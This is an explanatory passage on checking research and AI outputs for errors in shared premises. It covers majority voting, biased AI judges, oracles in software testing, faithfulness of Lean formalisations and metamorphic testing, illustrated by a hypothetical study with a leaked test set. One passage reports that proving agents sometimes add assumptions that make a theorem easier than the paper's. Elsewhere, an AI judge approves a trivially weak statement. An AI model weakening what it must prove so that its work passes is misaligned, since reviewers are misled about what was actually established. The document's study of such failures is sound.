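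Agreement can be an even weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, drawing 50 samples for each question. On GPQA Diamond, the largest model's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. The exact model versions were not recorded, but a smaller rerun with known versions gave similar accuracy and agreement. Ding points out that a model can repeat an answer because of a memorised rule of thumb, a shared misconception or a preference for one position in the list of options.

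### Agreement partway through

Some developers save computing time by asking a model for its current answer at intervals as it reasons, and stopping it once several answers in a row agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this on competition maths in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They first saved complete solutions, so that the interruptions could not affect the reasoning, and then asked for an answer after every 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

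In one test, a small reasoning model attempted 500 problems three times each. When three answers in a row within an attempt first agreed without any sign of hesitation, the agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time. When the model ran the same attempts to the end, its final answers were right 90.7% of the time. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the right one, 46.

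Requiring longer agreement did not solve the problem. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 stopping rules against three targets set in advance. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point if the rule saved at least 10% of the tokens, and the loosest allowed a fall of 3.5 points for a saving of 30%. No rule met any target. One rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops locked in an answer that the model later changed. Of these 216 stops, 155 kept a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, 45 kept a wrong answer that it would have replaced with another wrong one, and 16 kept a right answer that it would have changed to a wrong one.

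A rule based on the model's confidence at natural breaks in its reasoning met all three targets. The model's output therefore contained evidence about whether it had finished, but agreement between answers was a poor measure of it. More reasoning would have corrected most of these errors, so most were not shared-premise errors. They still show that repetition is weak evidence of correctness when the answers depend on one another. Each new answer builds on the same reasoning as the one before, so an early mistake affects all of them until the model revises it.

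### Asking one judge again

Developers also use models as judges to choose the better of two texts. Repeating the question removes some of the noise in their verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. A vote over 11 verdicts was enough to match the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time. The study was small and used closely matched answers, so judges may well be steadier when one text is plainly better. It also measured only whether verdicts were stable, not whether they were correct, and a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

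Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found AI judges that were consistent but biased. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, showing the judges each pair of texts in both orders. A fair judge should choose the first text about half the time. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves (where 1 is perfect), yet Qwen chose its favoured position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%. As Norman and colleagues note, a judge that always chose the first text would agree with itself perfectly. The high agreement is also partly due to the study setting the models' randomness to zero. Most of the other judges had much less position bias. Rerunning a biased judge on the same pair in the same order would never reveal the bias, but swapping the texts does.

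### False premises in the prompt or the training

All samples from one model share the same prompt and weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and differ only in their random draws. A vote can therefore remove errors that the draws introduce, such as a dropped minus sign or a badly added column, if most samples avoid them. It cannot remove an error already in the prompt or the weights, because every sample starts from it.

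In the leaked-test study, suppose the AI author works out B's score 40 times. It gets 710 36 times and makes a different mistake each of the other four times. The majority vote is therefore 710, which is the correct total but still includes the 300 leaked questions.

Removing the statement that all the questions were new from the prompt would help only if the model had no other source for that claim. If the model had wrongly learned in training that the exam was published after B's training text was collected, its answers would still treat the questions as new in sample after sample, and a reader would find no error in the prompt.

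A few samples might still contain the right doubt. Suppose the author is asked 40 times whether the comparison was fair. It answers "yes" 37 times, but in the other three answers it notes that nobody has searched B's training text for the questions. A majority vote would return "yes" and discard those three answers, even though they suggest a useful check. Reading the dissenting answers is therefore more useful than counting them when a shared premise may be wrong.

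## The oracle problem: where a right answer to compare with comes from

A reviewer has to compare the work with something else to find a mistake that a model repeats in every sample, or one that every part of a paper depends on. Software testers use the word "oracle" for anything they can use to judge whether an output is correct, such as a list of known answers, a written specification, another program or a person. The oracle problem is that testers often don't have one. A computer can produce a million test inputs overnight, but somebody still has to know what the program should do with each one.

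Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "oracle" to William Howden in 1978. Elaine Weyuker disputed the assumption in early testing theory that a tester could look up the expected result. In 1981 she and Martin Davis proposed checking a program against a separately written one, a pseudo-oracle, when no better oracle exists. In "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982) she described programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which nobody would need if the answer were already known. Weyuker thought that testers mostly rely on partial oracles. For example, a tester who can't multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in her head can still tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

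Most research has no known right answer to compare its results with, because people run a study when they don't know how it will come out. Course slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, list "most scientific computation" among the programs written to find an unknown answer. There are exceptions, such as the factors of a large number, which are hard to find but which anyone can check by multiplying.

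A paper can also have excellent oracles for its parts and none for its conclusion. In the leaked-test study, the answer key shows whether B got each question right, so the total of 710 is correct, but there is no key for whether B is the better method. Careful marking may make that conclusion look better supported than it is.

Barr and colleagues define a good oracle by comparing it with an imaginary one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer. For any behaviour *a* of the program, an oracle D is

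- sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct;
- complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

An unsound oracle misses errors, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. People tend to discover false alarms because they investigate them. Few people investigate a passing result, so an oracle can keep a good reputation for years while missing every error of one kind.

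### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four kinds: specified, derived, implicit and human.

A specified oracle is a description of what a program should do, ideally in a formal language. Its counterpart in research is a study plan registered in advance, or a field's standard for how to run such a study. Comparing a paper with its plan can expose an assumption that the authors added later, but not one that was already in the plan. The plan can also be wrong, just as a program's specification can. DAISTS, an early testing system, ran a program's code alongside equations that described it, and a disagreement could mean a fault in either.

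Derived oracles come from other material, such as an earlier version of the program, a separately written program, the documentation, or a metamorphic relation (a rule for how outputs must change when inputs do). For a research paper, the equivalents are earlier studies, replications and reanalyses. They can expose errors in any premise they don't share with the paper. But some derived oracles share nearly all the premises of what they check. Daikon, a tool that infers rules from a program's runs, will infer a false rule from an error the program makes consistently. People don't reliably catch such rules either. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules Daikon inferred.

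An implicit oracle relies on the general knowledge that some outputs are wrong whatever the program is for. The standard example is a crash. In a paper, the equivalent might be a negative head count or a probability above 1. These checks need no knowledge of the subject, so they take little effort and are easy to automate, but they miss a false premise unless it leads to something impossible.

When nothing else is available, a person has to judge. Human oracles include peer reviewers, co-authors and specialist readers, and they can use knowledge that nobody has written down. They fail when they share the author's false belief or get their facts from the author. Fabrizio Pastore and colleagues paid online workers to judge program outputs, and found that the workers needed good enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A reviewer who depends on the author's documentation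 in the same way will usually adopt the author's premises too.

On the leaked-test study, the four might work out like this:

| Oracle | What it could be | Would it reveal the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A plan that requires questions new to both methods | Only if somebody checks B's training text against it |
| Derived | Scores for A and B on a freshly written exam | Very likely, because B's lead would disappear |
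| Implicit | A rule that a score must lie between 0 and 1,000 | No |
| Human | A reviewer who knows that old exams circulate online | Possibly, if the reviewer asks for the training text |

### Every oracle can mislead

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner argues that no oracle is authoritative. He calls oracles heuristics, meaning tools that help with a decision but sometimes lead to the wrong one. He takes much of the argument from Doug Hoffman, who pointed out in 1998 that nobody can fully specify the state of a computer before and after a test. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 passes the test even if it took ten hours, filled the memory or deleted a file. Running diagnostics for all these faults doesn't solve the problem, because each one changes the state of the machine that the next one examines.

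Hoffman advised thinking about which incomplete oracles to combine. For detecting errors in shared premises, that choice depends on where each oracle gets its information. James Bach and Michael Bolton list eight kinds of consistency that testers look for, a list Kaner finds more useful for explaining a bug than for designing a test. Two of them, consistency within the product and consistency with what its makers claim about it, would usually be self-consistency checks when applied to a research paper. Others, such as consistency with comparable products or with outside standards, bring in new information.

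### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a piece of work meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is right. The University of Leeds' *Validation And Verification*, a teaching page for researchers who program, makes a similar distinction between checking a model's code and checking the conceptual model behind it. In the leaked-test study, verification would check whether the scoring code follows the marking rules, while validation would check whether a score on these 1,000 questions measures how well a method handles new ones. If a shared premise is part of the specification, an error in it can go undetected through any amount of verification.

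Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, use the words differently. They take verifying a model to mean establishing that it is true, and argue that this is impossible for a model of a natural system. Truth can be demonstrated only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the symbols have fixed meanings and nothing depends on measurement.

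A groundwater model is open in several ways. It requires values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but geologists measure this at a limited number of places, typically on a much smaller scale than the model uses. The measurements also rest on their own assumptions. More than one model can fit the same data. Two errors can cancel, so that a faulty model gives the right output and nobody can tell it is faulty.

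Oreskes and her co-authors are especially critical of a common way to "verify" such models. The modeller adjusts the model until it reproduces half of the data, then compares it with the other half. The model usually fits the second half badly, so the modeller adjusts it again. The second half is then part of the fitting and no longer provides an independent test. This mattered in practice because planners wanted to use such models to judge whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

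They conclude that verification is impossible, but this rules out only certainty. They accept that observations can confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable, and that numerous and varied observations do this better.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematical proof is the standard example of a closed system, so it should be the work most able to do without an outside oracle. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in this form is called formalisation, and AI now does it on a large scale. Anthropic released a complete Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

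Lean is close to an ideal oracle for verification. Once its kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean is proved, and no reviewer needs to look for a gap in the argument, however long it is. But Lean can't serve as an oracle for validation, because the kernel can't check whether the Lean statement means what the mathematicians had in mind. Their intention isn't part of its input.

(The software around the kernel can fail, too. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success on proofs the kernel had never properly checked. It affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover. Lean's developers fixed it, and evaluators can now use a stricter checking tool called comparator.)

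*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) has a compact example of a statement going wrong. The extreme value theorem, as usually put, is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful version for a non-empty compact set K is that some point x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. There are two easy ways to spoil it:

- Leave out "non-empty". The statement is now false, because an empty set has no points at all.
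- Swap the order, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). The statement is now true but worthless, because x can simply be y.

Nobody can prove the false version, so people who try have a fair chance of finding the error. The worthless version has a one-line proof, which the kernel will accept. Requiring a machine-checked proof therefore helps catch statements that are too strong, but not ones that are too weak.

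Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied exactly from a textbook, without warning. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error.

### Statements that missed their meaning

Such errors are common in the problem sets that researchers use to test AI provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in both English and Lean. The two versions differed for more than half of the problems. Sixteen of the Lean statements were impossible to prove, and many others were easier than the original problems.

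Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five such sets in 13 released versions and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checks could certify a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that contradict one another. These figures aren't an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless. To see the effect on scores, the researchers repaired 20 certified defects by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the 20 flawed statements. After the repairs, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores instead.

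Human auditors are also fallible oracles. One of their examples of a missing assumption is a Lean version of a textbook exercise about linear maps, which leaves out the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. They write that the theorem needs this condition, but it holds without it given the axiom of choice, which Lean's main library uses. The Lean version does differ from the exercise, but it is a true and more general theorem.

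The best-known case involves one of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the first step was to confirm that the statement was right. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had correctly proved the easier one, which Erdős published in two problem collections in 1997. The proof did not address the harder one, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who wrote that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Without it the problem follows from a known result, and nobody had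 noticed until Aristotle found the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation. Bloom's account suggests that the error came before the translation into Lean, because the Lean statement matched a question that Erdős published but may have miswritten. Bloom calls this speculation, and Erdős and his co-authors may simply have overlooked the easy argument. If Bloom's guess is right, a perfect translation would have reproduced the mistake in Lean. Comparing the Lean version with the published wording wouldn't have revealed it, but comparing it with the 1996 paper might have.

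AI provers have exposed simpler mistakes in other Erdős problems. The Lean version of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0, and problem 56 lacked a hypothesis. A statement that is too weak is more likely to have a short proof, so an unexpectedly short proof of an old problem is a reason to reread the statement. The statement may still be correct, because some old problems are easy and nobody had seriously tried them. Bloom said he had never tried problem 124.

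### Checking that a statement is faithful

In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean and prove the results. Every project compiled with no gaps in the proofs. But when four experts compared the statements with the papers, with two experts on each paper, they found that 21 of 494 items (4.3%) didn't preserve the meaning of the source. The errors were concentrated in seven papers and affected 6 of 24 items in the worst one.

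One of the 21 came from a remark that the path of a certain system converges if a function has a property called Kadec–Klee. The Lean version left out the path, and it assumed the property and concluded the same property. An AI checker had approved the statement, and Lean accepted the one-word proof *id*, the function that returns its input.

A statement can change while the agents are trying to prove it. If they fail repeatedly and decide that an assumption is missing, they may add it. Sometimes this restores a condition that the paper set out elsewhere, and sometimes it makes the theorem easier than the one in the paper. The same danger arises with the groundwater models, where the modeller keeps adjusting until the test passes. Bai and colleagues sensibly had their experts review the statements after the proofs were finished.

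Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured a similar effect on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, which used GPT-5.2 and could read Lean's error messages, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted translations of only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers examined the 67 valid translations that the judges had rejected and confirmed 54 as real errors, so nearly a quarter of all the statements became valid Lean with the wrong meaning. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in valid output, but nearly half of that gain came from translations the judges rejected.

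Newer models do much better. When the same test covered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a review found real translation errors in only 4 of their 54 rejected outputs. The true number may be higher, because the review looked only at outputs the judges had rejected, and one of the two AI reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 itself.

AI judges vary widely as oracles. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, an automated judge passed 97.5% of one system's translations, while human experts passed 62.7%. The two judges in *Beyond Compilation* were far stricter, and on a separate random sample they agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a checklist of error types, and it found 91% of the known errors, but only about a quarter of its flags were justified. Those flags are still useful for choosing what a human expert should read first.

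Researchers are also trying to make the comparison more exact. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses an AI checker that separately scores whether a Lean statement keeps the original's objects, direction and conclusion, and a good average can't make up for proving the converse. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), the checker has to match passages of the text with passages of Lean and read the definitions as well as the theorem, because a theorem can look right while a definition it depends on is wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests whether changing one number in a problem also changes the Lean version. *MathAtlas* (2026) supplies 200 labelled translations of graduate-level mathematics for testing the checkers.

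If two translations of one statement are equivalent, it may be possible to prove each from the other in Lean. Zhang and colleagues did this for 113 of 183 pairs. But such a proof shows only that the translations agree, and both may contain the same misreading.

A person still has to read the statement. The people who run Lean's formalisation leaderboard carefully review new problem statements before accepting them, while software verifies the solutions. Reviewing statements is much less work than checking whole proofs. The corrected versions of the 20 optimisation papers run to 110,910 lines of Lean, but a reader can learn what they establish from just the statements and the definitions behind them.

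The AI author of the leaked-test study could write its argument in Lean too. The theorem might be that if all 1,000 questions were new to both methods, and B's lead is larger than chance would explain, then B is the better method on such questions. With suitable definitions, the kernel would accept the proof. The premise that the questions were new, which nobody had examined, would be an explicit hypothesis in the theorem. A reader could see it and ask for evidence, but the evidence would have to come from B's training text.

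## Metamorphic relations: checking how results must change

A reviewer who can't get B's training text can still change the questions and see whether B's answers change as they should. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It avoids the oracle problem because the tester doesn't need to know what any single output should be, only a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how correct outputs must be related when the inputs change in a known way. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues, who surveyed the field, trace the method to a 1998 report by Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues.

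A route planner is a simple example. Few people could name the shortest route across a network of 10,000 roads. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from *a* to *b* must be as long as the shortest route from *b* to *a*. A planner that gives 14 km in one direction and 15 km in the other has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the right distance.

Checking a metamorphic relation resembles a self-consistency check, since it compares outputs only with other outputs. But the relation can contain knowledge that did not come from the program or its author, and how much it can reveal depends on how much of that knowledge it contains.

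### Definition and procedure

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NOETHER*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(P(x₁), …, P(xₙ))

Here P is the program and x₁ to xₙ are inputs. If the inputs satisfy R_in, the outputs of a correct program must satisfy R_out. For the route planner, R_in holds when two requests use the same map but swap the start and end points, and R_out holds when the two distances are equal.

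The procedure has five steps, which Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, set out roughly as follows:

1. Work out a relation from what is known about the problem, usually from the program's specification.
2. Choose a source input by any ordinary method, such as picking one at random.
3. Change it as the relation prescribes to get a follow-up input.
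4. Run the program on both.
5. Compare the two outputs. If they break the relation by more than rounding can explain, this is a violation, and either the program or the relation is wrong.

A computer can do everything after the first step, so one good relation can supply thousands of tests.

### Three relations for a sine program

The sine function takes an angle, normally in radians, where π is half a turn. Suppose a program wrongly reads its input as degrees. A tester who doesn't know the sine of any particular angle could check that sin(−x) = −sin(x). The faulty program passes for every x, because reversing an angle reverses the sign of its sine in any unit.

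The relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) exposes the mistake. For x = 1, the program returns the sine of 1 degree, about 0.0175. For π − 1, or about 2.14, it returns the sine of 2.14 degrees, about 0.0374, though the two results should be equal. The relation can detect a wrong unit because π is half a turn only in radians, so whoever wrote it put knowledge of the correct unit into it.

Now suppose the program reads radians correctly but multiplies every result by 1.1. Both relations still hold because the factor appears on both sides. But sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) should equal 1, and the program gives 1.21. The constant 1 makes it possible to detect an error in the output's scale, just as π makes it possible to detect an error in the input's unit.

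| What the program computes | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine of x degrees | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1.1 × sin(x) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| −sin(x) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last row shows that even three relations can leave an obvious error undetected. A program with every sign reversed satisfies them all.

A metamorphic relation exposes a false premise only if the relation fails when the premise is false. If the relation holds either way, passing the check gives no evidence about whether the premise is true.

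Testers who choose relations for convenience can miss errors. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Kanewala and Chen imagine two people who can run only one test of a sine program that takes degrees. An electrical engineer picks sin(x + 360) = sin(x), because alternating current repeats, and a land surveyor picks sin(−x) = −sin(x), because surveyors measure angles in both directions. Both choices are sensible, but if the program wrongly reads its input as radians, only the engineer's test will reveal the error. For x = 1, her two results would be about 0.84 and 0.28.

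### How many errors the method catches

Liu and colleagues tested how close a set of metamorphic relations can come to replacing an oracle. They chose five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, for tasks such as multiplying matrices and solving the knapsack problem. Students with no experience of metamorphic testing received three hours of training, then worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program to write relations. After trainers discarded the few invalid relations, 99 distinct ones remained.

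The researchers then used a tool to make 4,733 faulty copies of the programs, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic operator. They scored each set of relations by

(m − c) / (o − c)

where m is the number of faulty copies that the relations caught, c is the number that random testing caught from crashes alone, and o is the number that random testing caught with the original program as an oracle. A score of 0 means that the relations were no better than waiting for a crash, and 1 means that they were as good as the oracle.

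On average, it took three to six relations to reach a score of 0.9, depending on the program. All of a program's relations together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores can exceed 1 because the follow-up inputs sometimes reach faults that the random inputs miss. Of the 99 individual relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 alone and 14 scored below 0.1. Relations that experienced testers judged dissimilar generally caught more faults than the same number picked at random, as one would expect if similar relations miss the same errors.

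The students' relations also revealed three real faults in the published code before the experiment began. In the matrix program, one line set element 0 of an array instead of element 1. Seventeen of the 22 relations for that program exposed this fault.

These results are impressive for a day's work by beginners, but nearly all the faults were coding mistakes. Liu and colleagues had checked the specifications carefully before giving them to the students, and they note that mistakes in a specification weaken the method. For example, if the route planner's specification says that every road runs both ways, the tester will write the relation about swapping the start and the destination, and the program will pass even though it sends drivers the wrong way in a city with one-way streets.

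Spreadsheets are a harder test because the people who write them are seldom programmers. Poon, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, tested five real spreadsheets containing faults their developers had made by accident. After an hour's instruction, five people without IT training wrote 43 relations for them. One spreadsheet averaged air pollution readings, so reordering the readings should leave the average unchanged, and doubling them all should double it. The researchers ran five pairs of inputs for each relation. About 33% of the relations and 24% of the pairs revealed a fault. Together, the relations caught all six types of fault.

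The other two-thirds of the relations passed even though the spreadsheets were wrong. In an invented example from the same study, a supermarket wants to count products that sell fast but make no profit, and the formula mistakenly counts slow sellers with a profit of exactly zero. If the tester adds ten fast-selling, unprofitable products, the count should rise by ten, but it stays the same, which exposes the fault. If the tester instead adds a fast-selling, profitable product and then sets every price equal to cost, the correct count should rise. But the faulty count will usually rise too, because all the slow sellers now make zero profit. The tester sees the expected increase and may conclude that the formula works.

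People also think of different relations. In the experiment, about 37% of the relations each came from only one of the five participants, so a second or third person is likely to add new ones.

Kanewala and Chen describe three uses on scientific code:

- Laura Pullum and Ozgur Ozmen wrote 11 relations for two epidemic models fitted to data from the 1918 influenza outbreak. Each relation said how the output should respond to a change in the model's parameters. They found an error in how one of the models produced its output.
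- In a program that works out the shapes of molecules from scattered X-rays, relations caught 191 of 212 planted faults. Experts who looked at outputs from faulty versions couldn't tell that anything was wrong.
- In a simulation of light passing through biological tissue, a violation led the developers to real faults. The relations also caught 135 of 150 planted ones.

Metamorphic relations caught about 90% of the planted faults in both tests, but they can catch far fewer. Li, Yang and colleagues cite a test on programs that learn to classify data, where existing relations caught 14.8% of 709 planted faults. One likely reason is that people know exactly how a matrix product must change when the matrices change, but not how a learned classification must change.

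### Unit errors in AI-written models

Relations are most dependable when they come from a mathematical theory. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, used the theory of linear programming to test models that AI systems write from a description of a planning problem in words. Each model has a goal, such as minimizing cost, and constraints, such as each supplier's capacity. The theory determines how the best achievable result must change when the numbers change. For example, more capacity can never make the best plan more expensive.

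One of their tests swaps all the numbers belonging to two interchangeable items. Suppose a firm needs 100 crates, two suppliers can each provide up to 60, and they charge $2 and $3 a crate. The cheapest plan costs $240, and swapping the suppliers' prices can't change that. If the AI system makes a unit error and multiplies the first supplier's price by ten, the model's lowest cost is $980 before the swap and $1,320 after it, so the model fails the test. It would pass a test that only raises one price and checks that the cost doesn't fall.

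Li and Hai proved that when tests rely on the model's own structure, changing a single number can't reveal this kind of error, but a suitable swap can. They then planted 750 such errors in correct models. The tests caught 38.8% of them, nearly all by swapping. Many problems have no two interchangeable items to swap.

If the AI system doubles *every* price, no test in the set detects it, and the detection rate was 0% in 326 attempts. Li and Hai consider this harmless because the best plan stays the same. That is true for a firm that needs a plan, but a research paper that reported the cost would be wrong by a factor of two.

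### When the relation is wrong

A violation is evidence against the program only if the relation holds. Li and Hai compared their tests with an earlier method that cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and raises an alarm if the best result changes by less than 5%. But a factory with a half-empty warehouse may be unaffected if the warehouse shrinks. The earlier method raised an alarm on 54.9% of 326 correct models, whereas their theory-based tests raised none.

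Relations drawn from physics also hold only under certain conditions. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks that imitate fluid-flow simulations. Mirroring the input should mirror the flow, but only if the channel and the grid of measuring points are symmetric. A relation based on conservation of fluid volume is valid for a liquid but not for compressible air. The researchers therefore required a reason for each relation, a check of its conditions and a tolerance larger than the measurement error.

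They also planted ten faults and recorded which relations detected them. The conservation relation detected faults at the boundaries of the flow and in the scaling of the data. The mirror relation detected mix-ups of physical quantities or of connections between points. Renumbering the points exposed none of the ten, because every faulty version still treated the points alike whatever their numbers, and so passed that test to the limit of the computer's precision.

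### Rewording the leaked questions

The leaked-test study includes both finished methods, so a reviewer can run them on altered questions. The order of the questions shouldn't affect the score, and B still scores 71% when they are shuffled. This check is like renumbering the points in the fluid simulation. Shuffling could reveal a fault in the scoring code, such as answers matched to the wrong questions, but not the leak, because B can reproduce the leaked answers in any order.

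Rewording the questions without changing their meaning is more revealing. Suppose B now gets 195 of the 300 leaked questions right instead of 276, and still gets 434 of the other 700. Its score falls from 71% to 62.9%, while method A stays at 62%. The relation adds the outside knowledge that a method that understands a question should still answer it correctly after rewording, but one that has only memorized the exact wording may not.

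A is needed as a control because the rewording might have made the questions harder, for example by making some of them ambiguous. B would then have lost marks even without a leak, but A would have lost marks too, and B would probably have kept most of its lead. Since A's score didn't change, harder questions are a poor explanation for B's loss of 8.1 points. B's remaining lead of 0.9 points is well within the range of chance.

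The comparison with A does not rule out that B is more sensitive to wording. To test this, the reviewer could write new questions, reword them, and count how often B changes its answer, which doesn't require an answer key. If B is as steady as A on questions it can't have seen, memory is the better explanation for its drop on the old ones.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test by De Koning and colleagues on AI systems that repair faulty programs. When they rewrote well-known test programs without changing what the programs do, the systems performed worse, and the drops were related to signs that the models already knew the originals. The tests are also easy to run in bulk. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 of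 them on three language models, using 36 relations.

Rewording has two weaknesses. First, it may change the meaning by accident. The survey reports that many publicly shared methods meant to rewrite code without changing its behaviour do change it. Second, B could have memorised the content of the questions so well that it recognised them in any form. To check for this, the reviewer could change a question so that the right answer changes too. If the reviewer changes three boxes of 12 pencils to four, the right answer goes from 36 to 48, and a method that still answers 36 is probably recalling the old question. But somebody has to work out the new answers.

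### Relations for research results

Much research has no program to test, but it usually has an analysis that a reviewer can rerun on changed data. In a fictitious study, pupils who had tutoring scored 6 points higher in an exam than pupils who didn't, and the study concludes that tutoring raises marks. A reviewer could try four changes.

**Different units.** If the reviewer converts marks out of 100 into marks out of 20, the estimated effect should shrink to a fifth and the p-value should stay the same. If either doesn't, the cause may be a number fixed in the code, such as a pass mark of 50. But a conversion can't reveal that the data were in the wrong unit from the start, as in the earlier example of the sensor that reports in pounds.

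In a placebo outcome test, the reviewer replaces the outcome with one that the treatment can't have affected, and the effect should disappear. Here, that could be the exam that the pupils took a year before the tutoring. If the tutored pupils were already 5 points ahead, most of the difference existed before the tutoring began. This tests the premise that the two groups were comparable, which recalculating the original table couldn't do. Marks in another subject might be a poor placebo, because tutoring in mathematics could also help with physics.

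**Shuffled labels.** The reviewer randomly reassigns which pupils count as tutored, many times over. About 5% of the shuffles should give a p-value below 0.05. If far more do, the analysis finds effects where there are none. This check can miss a mistake if the reviewer shuffles the wrong units. Suppose the school tutored whole classes and some classes are better than others, but the analysis treats every pupil as independent. Shuffling individual pupils will still give about 5% and hide the mistake, while shuffling whole classes will give well over 5% and reveal it.

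A reviewer can test the analysis by adding a known effect to the data. If the reviewer adds 5 points to every tutored pupil's mark, the estimated effect of tutoring should rise by exactly 5. If it rises by only 4, the code may be capping marks at 100 or dropping some pupils. But an original estimate of 6 points would rise to 11 whether or not tutoring caused those 6 points. Fully simulated data have a similar limit. If the reviewer simulates comparable groups, the analysis will recover the right effect however different the real groups were.

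Only the placebo outcome tests whether tutoring caused the difference; the other three mostly test the code and the statistics. The same is true when a reviewer applies all four to the leaked-test study, as the table shows. The table also includes the two changes to the questions for comparison.

| Change | Expected if all the questions were new | With the leak | Exposes the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
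| Shuffle the order of the questions | No change | No change | No |
| Reword the questions | A and B change by similar amounts | B falls to 62.9%, A stays at 62% | Yes |
| Report scores as fractions | The lead becomes 0.09 | The lead becomes 0.09 | No |
| Use only questions where B's new technique should not help | No lead | B leads by about 9 points | Yes |
| Shuffle the answer key (four options per question) | Both fall to about 25% | Both fall to about 25% | No |
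| Mark 50 of B's wrong answers as right | The lead rises by 5 points | The lead rises by 5 points | No |

The placebo row assumes that the leaked questions are spread evenly and that the reviewer knows enough about B to say where it should have no advantage. For example, if B's only new feature were a calculator, it shouldn't beat A on history dates.

### Relations written by the AI author

An AI system can propose metamorphic relations in seconds, which removes the slowest step in the procedure. But if the same system wrote the study, the relations it proposes may depend on the same false premise as the study. In the leaked-test study, the AI author might suggest shuffling the questions, dropping one subject at a time and rescaling the scores, and B would pass every test.

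Research on ordinary software tests suggests that this is a real danger. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs for three sets of programming tasks and kept only those that gave wrong outputs. The same models then wrote tests. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. It barely helped to give the model the description as well as the code, to ask it to reason step by step, or to ask it to check its own tests.

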